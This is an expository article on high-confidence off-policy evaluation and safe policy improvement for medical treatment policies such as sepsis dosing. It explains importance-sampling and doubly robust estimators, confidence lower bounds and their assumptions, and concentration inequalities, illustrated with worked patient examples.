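# High-confidence off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement in medical decision-making

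## Judging an untried treatment policy from patient records

High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) is a statistical method for judging a decision rule, or *policy*, that nobody has used yet. It uses records of decisions that people or machines made under another policy, and the results of those decisions, to calculate a lower bound that the new policy's average result exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In safe policy improvement, an algorithm proposes the new policy only if this bound exceeds a stated baseline, usually the performance of current practice; otherwise current practice stays. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects may appear only much later.

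*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) posed the problem of putting a confidence bound on a new policy's performance using old data. Existing methods could estimate that performance, but they gave no confidence bound for sequences of decisions. The paper lists automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol and systems for diagnosing patients among the applications held back by safety concerns. Its own tests were non-medical, using a standard toy problem and a simulator of visitors to a large company's website. In the simulator, which was fitted to real data, a program chose between two classes of advertisement and counted clicks. Whoever runs such a program can look up its probability of showing each advertisement, but nobody can look up a doctor's probability of choosing each treatment, and this causes much of the difficulty in medicine.

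The doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) uses the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease as its motivating example. In that example, a new treatment policy counts as safe to deploy only if it is guaranteed, with high confidence, to be at least as good as what doctors already do.

### Why clinicians cannot simply try a new dosing policy

Much of the medical work concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. When blood pressure falls, clinicians give intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and vasopressors also carry risks.

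The right balance between the two is unsettled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) allow either liberal or restrictive further fluids for a patient who still has poor circulation after the first 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram. The panel rated the evidence for this advice as low-certainty.

A randomised trial is the obvious remedy. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) reported one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors, for at most 24 hours per patient. Enrolling 1,000 patients took 51 hospitals in three countries just over four years. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups ran from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more.

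That trial took four years to compare two broad strategies. A reinforcement-learning policy is much more detailed, since it sets a dose of each treatment every four hours according to the patient's condition, and there are many candidate policies. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and learned a sepsis policy from hospital data. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on about 26% of treatment choices. Testing even a handful of such policies would be impractical if each trial took four years.

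Trying such policies untested also raises an ethical objection. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that the policies they learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contained plenty of evidence that aggressive treatment goes with death and almost none about what happens without it. A trial of that policy would have withheld treatment from the people most likely to die. Researchers therefore want some evidence from existing records first, and often have no other kind. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, rules out evaluating its policies by using them because they are not for testing on live patients.

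### From hospital records to trajectories

Intensive care units produce unusually dense records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public database of 73,181 intensive-care stays by 50,920 patients at one Boston hospital, from admissions between 2008 and 2019. Each infusion has a start time, an end time, a rate and an amount. Vital signs and laboratory results are also timestamped, and hospital and state records supply dates of death up to a year after a patient's last discharge. The data are patchy in places because staff collected them for patient care, not research.

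The database records the outcome of the treatment each patient received, but not the outcomes of the alternatives. It also doesn't record the probability that the clinician would have chosen one of those alternatives, which the method below needs.

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers divide each stay into steps, usually of four hours, and define a few quantities. The *state*, written s, summarises the patient at the start of a step. Gottesman and colleagues built theirs from 47 measurements, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, on 19,275 patients in an earlier version of the same database. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 20. There is no agreed list, and choosing the measurements requires medical judgement about what matters for treatment.

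The *action*, a, is what the clinician does during the step. Both groups sorted fluid doses into five levels (zero and four bands of increasing size) and did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. The action does not include antibiotics or anything else the patient receives.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy*, b, produced the data, and b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians take action a with a patient in state s. The *evaluation policy*, π, is the new policy being judged, and π(a|s) is the probability of that action if clinicians followed π. A policy may put all its probability on a single action in each state, as a firm dosing protocol would. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned an evaluation policy from intensive-care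 records and had to judge it on patients whom clinicians had treated in their own way.

After each step comes a *reward*, r, a number expressing how good the immediate result was. In sepsis work it is commonly zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. One patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, τ, and the *return*, G, is the sum of its rewards. Thomas and colleagues rescale the return to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the distance from the lowest to the highest. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a survivor's return becomes 1 and that of a patient who dies becomes 0. (Many researchers also discount later rewards. Gottesman and colleagues shrank them by 5% per four-hour step, so that survival after a long stay counted for less than survival after a short one.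 The example below has no discounting.)

The *value* of a policy, V(π), is the average return it would obtain over the patient population. If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the value is the survival rate. A guarantee about value covers only this average, so a policy with a higher value might still be worse for some kinds of patient. It might also leave more survivors with damaged kidneys, because the reward does not include kidney damage.

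If clinicians could follow π with many patients, they could estimate V(π) simply by averaging the returns. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating V(π) from trajectories that b produced instead.

### The importance weight

The remedy is to count some patients more heavily than others. If a course of treatment is rare among clinicians but would be common under the new policy, the records contain too few patients who received it, so each should count as several. Patients whose treatment is common now but would become rare should each count as less than one.

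The *importance weight* makes this exact. For each decision, divide the probability of the recorded action under the evaluation policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, and multiply the ratios together over the whole trajectory:

w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

where T is the number of decisions. One recorded action that the new policy would never choose makes the entire weight zero. The ordinary *importance sampling* estimate multiplies each patient's return by that patient's weight and averages over all n patients:

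V̂(π) = (1/n) × [w(τ₁)G(τ₁) + w(τ₂)G(τ₂) + … + w(τₙ)G(τₙ)]

The technique is much older than HCOPE, and later researchers have refined it in several ways. But the exact bounds rely on the plain version being *unbiased*, which means that its estimates average to V(π) over repeated batches of patients.

### Why the average equals the new policy's value

Take a trajectory with two decisions. Its probability under the new policy is a product of alternating factors, some belonging to the patient and some to the policy:

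P(τ|π) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(outcome|s₁,a₁,s₂,a₂)

The factors written with p describe who arrives at the hospital and how their bodies respond to treatment. These factors are unknown, but they are the same under either policy, so the probability under the clinicians' policy, P(τ|b), differs from this expression only in having b in place of π. When we divide the two probabilities, every p cancels, leaving P(τ|π) / P(τ|b) = w(τ). The importance weight is therefore the ratio of the whole trajectory's probabilities under the two policies, and computing it doesn't require a model of how sepsis progresses.

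Now average the weighted return over the patients that clinicians produce, summing over all possible trajectories:

average of wG under b = Σ P(τ|b) × w(τ) × G(τ)

= Σ P(τ|b) × [P(τ|π) / P(τ|b)] × G(τ)

= Σ P(τ|π) × G(τ) = V(π)

Setting every return to 1 in the same derivation shows that the weights average exactly 1, which analysts can quickly check on real data.

The argument requires three conditions. The analyst must know b(a|s), because it is in the denominator of every ratio. The state must contain whatever influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcome; otherwise the p factors differ between the two policies and do not cancel. Finally, clinicians must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take in the same state, a condition called *overlap*. The first sum covers only trajectories that clinicians sometimes produce, so without overlap it does not match the last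 sum.

When overlap fails, the sum omits some trajectories that the new policy would generate. Because no return is below zero, these omissions can only bias the estimate downward. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix and conclude that a lower bound remains valid without overlap, though it may be needlessly low. This guarantee does not cover wrong values of b(a|s), which can bias the estimate in either direction.

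### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients each face two decisions about whether to receive a drug. At each decision, clinicians currently give the drug with probability 0.2, regardless of the patient's state. Under the new policy, they would give it with probability 0.8. The return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. The drug has no effect on survival, and 70% of patients survive under either policy, so both policies have a value of exactly 0.7. The example is a good test of an evaluation method because any conclusion that the new policy is better than current practice must be wrong.

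The ratio of probabilities is 0.8/0.2 = 4 each time a patient gets the drug and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 each time a patient does not. The weight is therefore 4 × 4 = 16 for a patient treated twice, 4 × 0.25 = 1 for a patient treated once, and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for a patient never treated. If the 1,000 patients divide exactly in proportion to the probabilities, the figures are as follows.

| Drug given | Weight | Patients in the records | Survivors | Survivors × weight | Patients expected under the new policy |
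|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 16 | 40 | 28 | 448 | 640 |
| Once | 1 | 320 | 224 | 224 | 320 |
| Never | 0.0625 | 640 | 448 | 28 | 40 |
| All patients | 1 on average | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |

After weighting, the 40 patients who received the drug twice count as 640, the number there would be under the new policy, and the 640 untreated patients count as 40. Adding up the weighted survivors and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.7, the correct value.

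A real batch of patients would probably not divide in exactly these proportions. Of the 700 points in the weighted total, 448 come from just 28 survivors in the twice-treated group. If chance had put 38 survivors in that group and ten fewer in the untreated group, overall survival would still be 70%, but the estimate would rise to about 0.86, and an analyst might well conclude that the new policy saves lives. Roughly one batch in 25 would have at least ten extra survivors in the twice-treated group.

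## Point estimates and lower bounds: what each one says

The estimate of 0.86 in that unlucky batch is far from the true value of 0.7, and an analyst who sees only the estimate cannot tell. Some researchers have addressed this problem by looking for estimators whose errors are usually smaller. Others have looked for a deliberately cautious figure, with a known limit on how often it comes out too high. Clinical papers use both, and the two are easy to confuse.

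Some kinds of error don't appear when the drug has no effect, so we now change the example so that patients who receive the drug twice survive only 40% of the time. Everything else stays the same. Clinicians give the drug twice to only 4% of patients, so the value of current practice drops only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.688. The new policy would give it twice to 64% of patients, and its value is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.508. A good estimator should produce an estimate near 0.508, which would show that the new policy is dangerous.

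### Estimators that reweight the records

An estimator's error has two parts, bias and variance. *Bias* is the distance between the true value and the estimator's average over many batches of patients. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter around that average from batch to batch. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) uses mean squared error, the variance plus the squared bias, to judge estimators. By that standard, a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance.

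*Per-decision importance sampling* reduces variance without adding bias. A reward that arrives after the first decision cannot depend on the second, so the second ratio of probabilities only adds noise to it. The estimator therefore weights each reward by the ratios up to that point and no further. If wₜ is the product of a patient's first t ratios, then

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ over patients of [w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T]

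Thomas compared per-decision importance sampling with ordinary importance sampling on a small navigation puzzle, using 500,000 runs of a random policy to evaluate a better one. Both estimates averaged 0.900, the correct value, but the largest contribution from any single run was 68.3 under ordinary importance sampling and 1.6 under the per-decision version. The per-decision version seldom helps in sepsis research, because the only reward is usually survival at the end. Every ratio then applies to that reward, so the two formulas are the same.

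*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂(π) = [w(τ₁)G(τ₁) + … + w(τₙ)G(τₙ)] / [w(τ₁) + … + w(τₙ)]

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of the returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary importance sampling estimate can exceed 1. Suppose the ten extra survivors in the unlucky batch were ten extra patients who happened to receive the drug twice, making 50 in all. The weights would then add up to about 1,159 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 1,159 would lower the estimate from 0.86 to 0.74. WIS corrects for luck in who received the drug, but not for luck in who survived it. If 38 of the original 40 patients had lived, the weights would still total 1,000 and WIS would also give 0.86.

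But WIS is biased. With a single patient, the weight cancels and WIS returns that patient's outcome, so on average it estimates the value of current practice. As the number of patients grows, the average moves towards the value of the new policy. When there are few patients, the bias can hide harm. Suppose the drug is harmful when given twice and the records cover 20 patients. In 44% of such batches, nobody received the drug twice, and WIS then averages 0.7, although the new policy's value is 0.508.

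More data removes this bias only if there is overlap. In a medical version of Thomas's counterexample, clinicians always give drug B, and every patient lives. The new policy would choose between A and B with equal probability, and every patient given A would die. The new policy's value is 0.5, but WIS estimates it as 1 however many patients there are, because every patient in the records lived. Ordinary importance sampling gives each of these patients a weight of 0.5, so its estimate is 0.5.

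One can also combine the two ideas by applying WIS separately to the reward at each step. Thomas showed that an earlier version of this estimator could converge to the wrong value even when the two policies were identical, and supplied a corrected version.

### Estimators that predict outcomes

A different approach is to learn from the records how patients respond to treatment and then calculate what would happen under the new policy. Some analysts fit a full model of how one state leads to the next and run simulated patients through it. Others use *fitted Q evaluation*, which skips the simulation and works backwards from the last decision. Let Q̂ₜ(s,a) be the predicted total of rewards from step t onwards for a patient in state s who receives action a, after which clinicians follow π. At each step the analyst fits

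Q̂ₜ(s,a) ≈ average of [rₜ + Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) × Q̂ₜ₊₁(s′,a′)]

over the patients who were in state s and received a, where s′ is the state that came next. For the last decision the second term is zero. The estimate of V(π) is then the average over patients of Σ π(a|s₁) × Q̂₁(s₁,a). No importance weights appear anywhere, so the variance is usually low.

The predictions can still be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose the drug is harmful when given twice, but the state at the second decision does not include whether the patient has already had it. Among patients in the data who receive the drug at the second decision, one in five had it before. Those patients survive 40% of the time, and the rest survive 70% of the time. The fitted prediction with the drug is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.64, and the prediction without it is 0.7. The new policy gives the drug with probability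 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.652, but the true value is 0.508. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object to such estimates because this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

Jiang and Li's own estimator keeps the predictions but uses importance weights to correct them. It too works backwards, this time along each patient's record:

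Dₜ = V̂ₜ(sₜ) + [π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)] × [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂ₜ(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here V̂ₜ(s) is the prediction averaged over the actions π might take, and D is zero after the last step. The average of D₁ over all patients is the *doubly robust* estimate. The last bracket is the prediction's error for this patient. When the predictions are good, these errors are small, so even a large weight has a limited effect on the estimate. The weighted errors also cancel the predictions' bias on average, even when the predictions are bad. In the example, the correction averages −0.144, which brings 0.652 down to exactly 0.508.

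The name "doubly robust" comes from statistics, where the analyst often has to estimate both the predictions and the action probabilities. With enough data, the method is unbiased if the model for either one has the correct form, but this guarantee does not hold if both models are wrong.

Good predictions also cannot remove all the variance. When the drug has no effect, the ideal prediction is 0.7 for every patient. With 1,000 patients, using this prediction reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.083 to 0.047. Some variance remains because nobody can predict exactly which patients will die. A patient who received the drug twice and died still contributes 0.7 − 16 × 0.7 = −10.5 to the average.

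Thomas and Brunskill also divided by the sum of the weights at each step, as WIS does. The resulting *weighted doubly robust* estimator has even less variance and a small bias that disappears with more data. The table compares the estimators on 1,000 patients when the drug is harmful and the true value is 0.508. The doubly robust rows use the flawed predictions above, taken from a large separate dataset.

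| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation between batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | 0.508 | 0.064 |
| WIS | 0.509 | 0.052 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, first dose left out of the state | 0.652 | 0.027 |
| Doubly robust | 0.508 | 0.056 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.509 | 0.051 |

Fitted Q evaluation is the most stable estimator in the table, but it is biased, so consistent results across new batches of data would not show that its estimate is correct. With only 20 patients, however, its typical error is about 0.25, bias included, compared with about 0.45 for ordinary importance sampling.

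Thomas and Brunskill found the same reversal in simulations. The weighted doubly robust estimator had a lower mean squared error than every other estimator that used importance weights. A fitted model sometimes had an error about ten times lower still when it could represent the problem correctly. When it could not, its error levelled off above zero with more data, while the weighted doubly robust estimator's error kept falling. Analysts seldom know which situation they are in, so Thomas and Brunskill also propose a blend called MAGIC, which uses importance weights for the early part of a trajectory and a model for the rest, in proportions chosen from the data.

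Medical studies now commonly report several estimates together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives four for each policy: simulated patients, fitted Q evaluation, WIS and weighted doubly robust. Agreement among the four is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if they were independent. The weighted doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted values as fitted Q evaluation, and all four start from the same description of the patient. Pei and colleagues rely mainly on a doubly robust estimate, with predictions averaged over three separately trained networks. Averaging reduces the randomness from training but does not remove errors that all three networks share.

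Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained a neural network to produce point estimates, using simulated decision problems with known answers. On a simulated sepsis task with 24 to 160 patients, its average error was 0.065, compared with 0.199 for the best of six existing methods.

### The guarantee, stated exactly

A lower bound comes from a procedure L that takes a dataset D and a permitted error rate δ and returns a number. The procedure gives a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ if

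Pr[L(D, δ) ≤ V(π)] ≥ 1 − δ

for every population of patients and every way they might respond to treatment, within the assumptions listed at the end of this section. Only D is random in this expression. The new policy, the clinicians' policy and δ are all fixed, and V(π) is a fixed number that nobody knows.

In the example, suppose researchers collected 10,000 separate batches of 1,000 patients, all treated by the same clinicians in the same way, and ran the procedure on each batch. With δ = 0.05, they should expect no more than about 500 results to be above the true value. The definition doesn't limit how far below the true value the other results can be.

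The definition of a 95% lower bound doesn't require every result to be believable. A procedure that ignores the patient data and returns 0 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05 meets the definition, because 0 is never too high a bound on the survival rate. But whenever it returns 1, the bound is wrong unless every patient would survive under the policy. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many datasets, and is not necessarily the probability that a particular bound is correct.

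Thomas reports that people often misunderstand what a confidence lower bound means, and gives the example of a researcher who obtains a 95% lower bound of 0.8 for an executive. The researcher can correctly say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's performance. It would be wrong to say that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because nothing random remains once the data have been collected, and the performance either is at least 0.8 or is not.

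A policy that passes a 95% test can have much less than a 95% chance of being better than current practice. Suppose 200 research teams each test one new treatment policy on their own patients, and only 20 of the 200 policies are better than current practice. The guarantee allows up to 5% of the other 180, or nine policies, to pass. If half of the 20 better policies also pass, nine of the 19 passing policies could be no better than current practice. Calculating the probability that a given policy is better requires a judgement, made before seeing the data, of how often such policies are better. A Bayesian analysis includes this judgement and can support a statement like "probably at least 0.8", but a confidence bound is calculated without it and cannot.

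An estimator can have a small average error and still fail as a lower bound. The error of 0.065 reported by Yu and colleagues is an average over many simulated sepsis problems, and it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. An estimator that is always 0.06 too high would have a slightly smaller average error, but it would be wrong every time as a lower bound.

A *standard error*, which estimates how much a result would vary between batches, comes closer. With many patients and moderate weights, subtracting 1.645 standard errors from an unbiased estimate gives roughly a 95% lower bound. But analysts calculate the standard error from the same data, which may not include the patients who matter. In the earlier example of the drug with no effect, nobody received the drug twice in 44% of batches of 20 patients. In those batches, ordinary importance sampling gives about 0.26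 on average, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value of 0.7 is nearly five standard errors away. This error is safe for a lower bound because it makes the bound too low, but an analyst who used the same method for an upper bound would confidently reject an acceptable policy.

Finally, a lower bound on a policy's value applies to the average return across patients, not to each patient's return. If the bound is 0.65, no patient will have a return of 0.65, because each return is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies. If three in ten patients die, a lower bound that holds for 95% of individual returns can be no higher than 0.

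### Correct bounds that mislead or do not help

Thomas and colleagues used four different inequalities to calculate 95% lower bounds from the same 100,000 trajectories of a standard toy problem. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the bounds were 0.154, 0.055, −129,703 and −5,831,000. Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds are correct but add nothing to what was known without the data. A procedure that always returned 0 would also never be wrong. A useful bound must therefore be close to the true value as well as correct 95% of the time, and how close it gets depends on the inequality used.

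#### Better on average, worse for some

Even a tight lower bound on a policy's average value can hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose 80% of patients are robust and 20% are frail, and that 70% of each group survives under current practice. Under a new policy, 75% of the robust patients and 60% of the frail ones would survive. The policy's value, measured as overall survival, would rise from 0.70 to 0.72. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 more robust patients would survive and 20 more frail patients would die. With enough data, any sound lower bound will exceed 0.70 and the policy will pass. This result is correct under the procedure's guarantee, which covers only the average.

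An analyst who suspects this in advance can calculate a separate bound for each group, but each bound then rests on less data. Only about 200 of the 1,000 patients would be frail, and only about eight of those would have received the drug twice. Each bound would also have to hold with 97.5% confidence to guarantee 95% for the pair, because two 95% bounds are only guaranteed to both be right at least 90% of the time. And nobody can calculate a separate bound for every group that might turn out to matter.

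Even within a uniform group, an average does not show how many individuals a policy harms. If survival rises from 70% to 75%, the new policy may save 5% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 30% and kill 25% who would otherwise have lived. Both cases give the same survival rates, and a larger dataset cannot distinguish them because each patient receives only one course of treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done. In papers that call a policy safe based on a lower bound, "safe" means safe on average. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, add that even this describes what one may believe about the policy given the data, not a property of the policy itself.

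Some extensions cover quantities other than the average return. Thomas allows the return to be any score between 0 and 1, so an analyst can set it to 1 when a patient's result exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Bounds at several thresholds then give bounds on the median or another quantile. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas extended high-confidence bounds to the variance of the return in 2021. Conformal off-policy evaluation, a line of work cited in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aims to give a range that contains a new patient's return with a chosen probability.

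#### A failed test

If the lower bound falls below the baseline, the new policy may be worse, or there may be too little data to show that it is better. In Thomas and colleagues' advertising simulator, the new policy earned about 0.086 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. The 95% lower bound needed records from about 2 million visitors to reach 0.077 and pass the test. With far fewer records, the better policy would have failed. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore returns "no solution found" when no policy passes, which does not mean that the old policy is best.

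Showing that a policy is worse than the baseline requires an upper bound on its survival rate that is below the baseline's. One way to get this is to compute a lower bound on the death rate. If the new policy's death rate is at least 0.35 with 95% confidence, its survival rate is at most 0.65 with the same confidence. The range between the lower and upper bounds on survival may be wide, and if the baseline lies within it, there is not enough data to tell whether the new policy is better or worse. Clinical datasets are often so small that this is true of most policies.

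#### An uncertain baseline

When a new policy is tested against current practice, the value of current practice is uncertain too. In *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Brunskill (2020) writes the guarantee in two forms, requiring the chosen policy to do at least as well as either the current one or a fixed minimum. A hospital can choose the minimum, but it has to estimate its current survival rate from its patients. If 700 of 1,000 patients survived, the underlying rate under current practice could easily be 0.68 or 0.72. Comparing a new policy's lower bound of 0.705 with 0.70 as though 0.70 were exact would therefore overstate the evidence that the new policy is better.

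It is often better to bound the difference in value directly. For each patient, the analyst calculates (w − 1) × G, the weighted return minus the ordinary return. Under the same conditions as before, these differences average exactly V(π) − V(b), so a lower bound above zero means that the new policy is better. The gain in precision can be large when the two policies are similar. Suppose the drug has no effect and the new policy would give it with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2. For 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.015 for the estimate of the new policy's value but only 0.005 for the estimate of the difference, because most of the chance variation in survival affects both policies' estimates equally. If the new policy would give the drug with probability 0.8, the two standard deviations are almost the same, about 0.08, and bounding the difference hardly helps.

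#### The wrong reward

Point estimates and lower bounds both concern the return that the analyst defined. A policy that keeps more patients alive for 30 days will pass a test based on 30-day survival, even if many of those patients are unconscious on a ventilator. Thomas cites a 1964 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a goal-seeking machine produces what people ask for, not what they should have asked for. In 2015 Thomas knew of no specific remedy except revising the reward by trial and error.

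Trial and error on patients is hardly acceptable, but analysts can at least calculate bounds for several returns from the same records and weights. One possible return, between 0 and 1, is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital in the first 90, divided by 90. Analysts could then learn, before anyone tries a policy, that it passes on survival but not on this measure. Each additional test needs its own share of the permitted error, as it did with groups of patients. The records must also contain the outcome, and they often lack many that patients care about, such as pain or being able to live at home.

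### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ only under five assumptions.

Thomas and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the action probabilities, because each trajectory is labeled with the policy that produced it. The policies may differ between trajectories, so records from several hospitals with different known protocols could be used together. As in the derivation of the importance weight, the state must also contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Hospital records almost never meet both assumptions as stated.

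The lower bound assumes that trajectories are independent, meaning that one patient's record gives no information about the random variation in another's. If a dataset of 1,000 stays comes from 500 patients admitted twice each, treating the stays as independent makes the lower bound too high, possibly by a large margin. Outcomes are also correlated among patients who are in the unit during the same outbreak or staff shortage.

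The lower bound requires returns to have known limits. Survival meets this requirement automatically. Costs and days in hospital do not, so the analyst has to cap them, and the bound then applies to the capped values. Without limits, a policy could do well for nearly everyone but have a terrible average because of one patient in a million, and the analyst could not detect this in an ordinary dataset.

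A lower bound calculated from old records assumes that the environment is stable, meaning that patients treated under the new policy resemble those in the records and respond to treatment in the same way. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the data were collected. The old records would then make a policy that relies on the drug look better than it now is. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* says that the guarantee is only approximate when the environment does not exactly match its mathematical description, and that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because of such changes. Hospitals can't collect a new dataset every day. Many sepsis studies use a public database from a Boston hospital that ends in 2019, so a bound calculated from it applies to similar patients treated in a similar hospital.

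The policy must be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Jiang and Li state this requirement for ordinary importance sampling and for their own estimator, where it also covers the fitted predictions. In the unlucky batch of 1,000 patients, an algorithm searching for a good policy will favour the drug because ten extra survivors happened to receive it twice, and testing the resulting policy on the same patients counts that luck again. Analysts usually avoid this by dividing the patients at random, learning the policy and the predictions from one part, and calculating the bound from the other. Jiang and Li note that the policy and the predictions may share the first part. The reward, the baseline and δ must also be settled in advance, because an analyst who tries several and reports the one that passes has in effect run several tests.

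## Computing an exact lower bound

Once the analyst has chosen the policy, the reward and δ, the remaining problem is a general statistical one. Each patient contributes one number, the weighted return X = w(τ) × G(τ), whose average over the patient population is V(π). The analyst needs a lower bound on that average that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of X. To get one, the analyst uses a *concentration inequality*, a formula that bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

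### Why weighted returns are hard to bound

A weighted return is never negative, and its average is V(π), which is at most 1, but its maximum can be enormous. In the running example, the new policy would give a drug with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, so the largest possible value over two decisions is 4 × 4 = 16. A patient who stays for three days has 18 four-hour decisions, and the maximum becomes 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion. Clinicians would give the drug 18 times in a row to about one patient in four trillion. Nearly everyone else has a weighted return far below the maximum, and the average depends heavily on a few patients who may not be in the records.

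Some restriction on the possible values is unavoidable. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that, for variables with no limits in either direction, a valid test with a 5% error rate detects a higher average at most 5% of the time, however much higher it is. But a lower bound on the average needs only a known minimum, which is zero for weighted returns. If a huge value is possible but missing from the sample, the true average is higher than the data suggest, and a lower bound remains correct. The bound can be too high when a batch has too many large values, like the unlucky one in which 38 patients survived after receiving the drug twice, instead of 28.

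The best-known inequalities don't exploit this asymmetry, and they use the maximum anyway.

### Three general inequalities

Let X̄ be the average of n weighted returns and b the largest value that one could take. *Hoeffding's inequality*, from 1963 (also called Chernoff-Hoeffding), states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ X̄ − b × √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

This formula uses only the average of the data, so it must allow for the most spread-out distribution possible between 0 and b, which has a standard deviation of b/2.

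In the running example with no drug effect, suppose that the mean and variance among 1,000 patients equal their expected values, 0.70 and 6.90. The standard deviation is then 2.63, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for one as large as 8. It subtracts 16 × √(3.00/2,000) = 0.62 from the mean, which leaves a lower bound of 0.08. The true value is 0.70, so the bound is correct but gives almost no information.

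Maurer and Pontil's *empirical Bernstein inequality*, from 2009, also uses the sample variance, s²:

V(π) ≥ X̄ − √[2s² ln(2/δ) / n] − 7b ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

The maximum still appears, but it is divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as data accumulate. In the example, the variance term is 0.23 and the range term is 0.14, and the bound rises to 0.34.

*Anderson's inequality*, from 1969, uses the whole distribution of the sample. Sort the weighted returns from smallest, z₁, to largest, zₙ, and set z₀ = 0. With a constant that Massart supplied in 1990, the bound is

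V(π) ≥ zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min{1, i/n + √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]}

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The square root is a margin of error on the proportion of patients below any given value. The formula amounts to setting the largest √[n ln(2/δ)/2] weighted returns to zero and averaging again. For 1,000 patients that means the top 43, which include all 28 survivors who received the drug twice. Those 28 supplied 448 of the 700 points, so the bound falls to 0.24.

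Anderson's bound depends on the largest weighted return observed rather than the largest possible, which helps greatly when the possible maximum is in the billions. But Thomas and colleagues point out that it requires all the weighted returns to have the same distribution. Records from hospitals that follow different protocols would not meet this requirement, although the other two inequalities would still apply to them.

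### Cutting off the upper tail

Thomas and colleagues proved a version of the empirical Bernstein inequality in 2015 that does not depend on the largest possible weighted return. The weighted returns must be independent and non-negative, with expected values no higher than V(π). The analyst must also choose a cut-off c > 0 without looking at these data.

The proof begins by replacing every weighted return above c with c itself, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). No value goes up, so the average cannot go up either:

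E[Yᵢ] ≤ E[Xᵢ] ≤ V(π)

Any lower bound on the average of Y is therefore also a lower bound on V(π).

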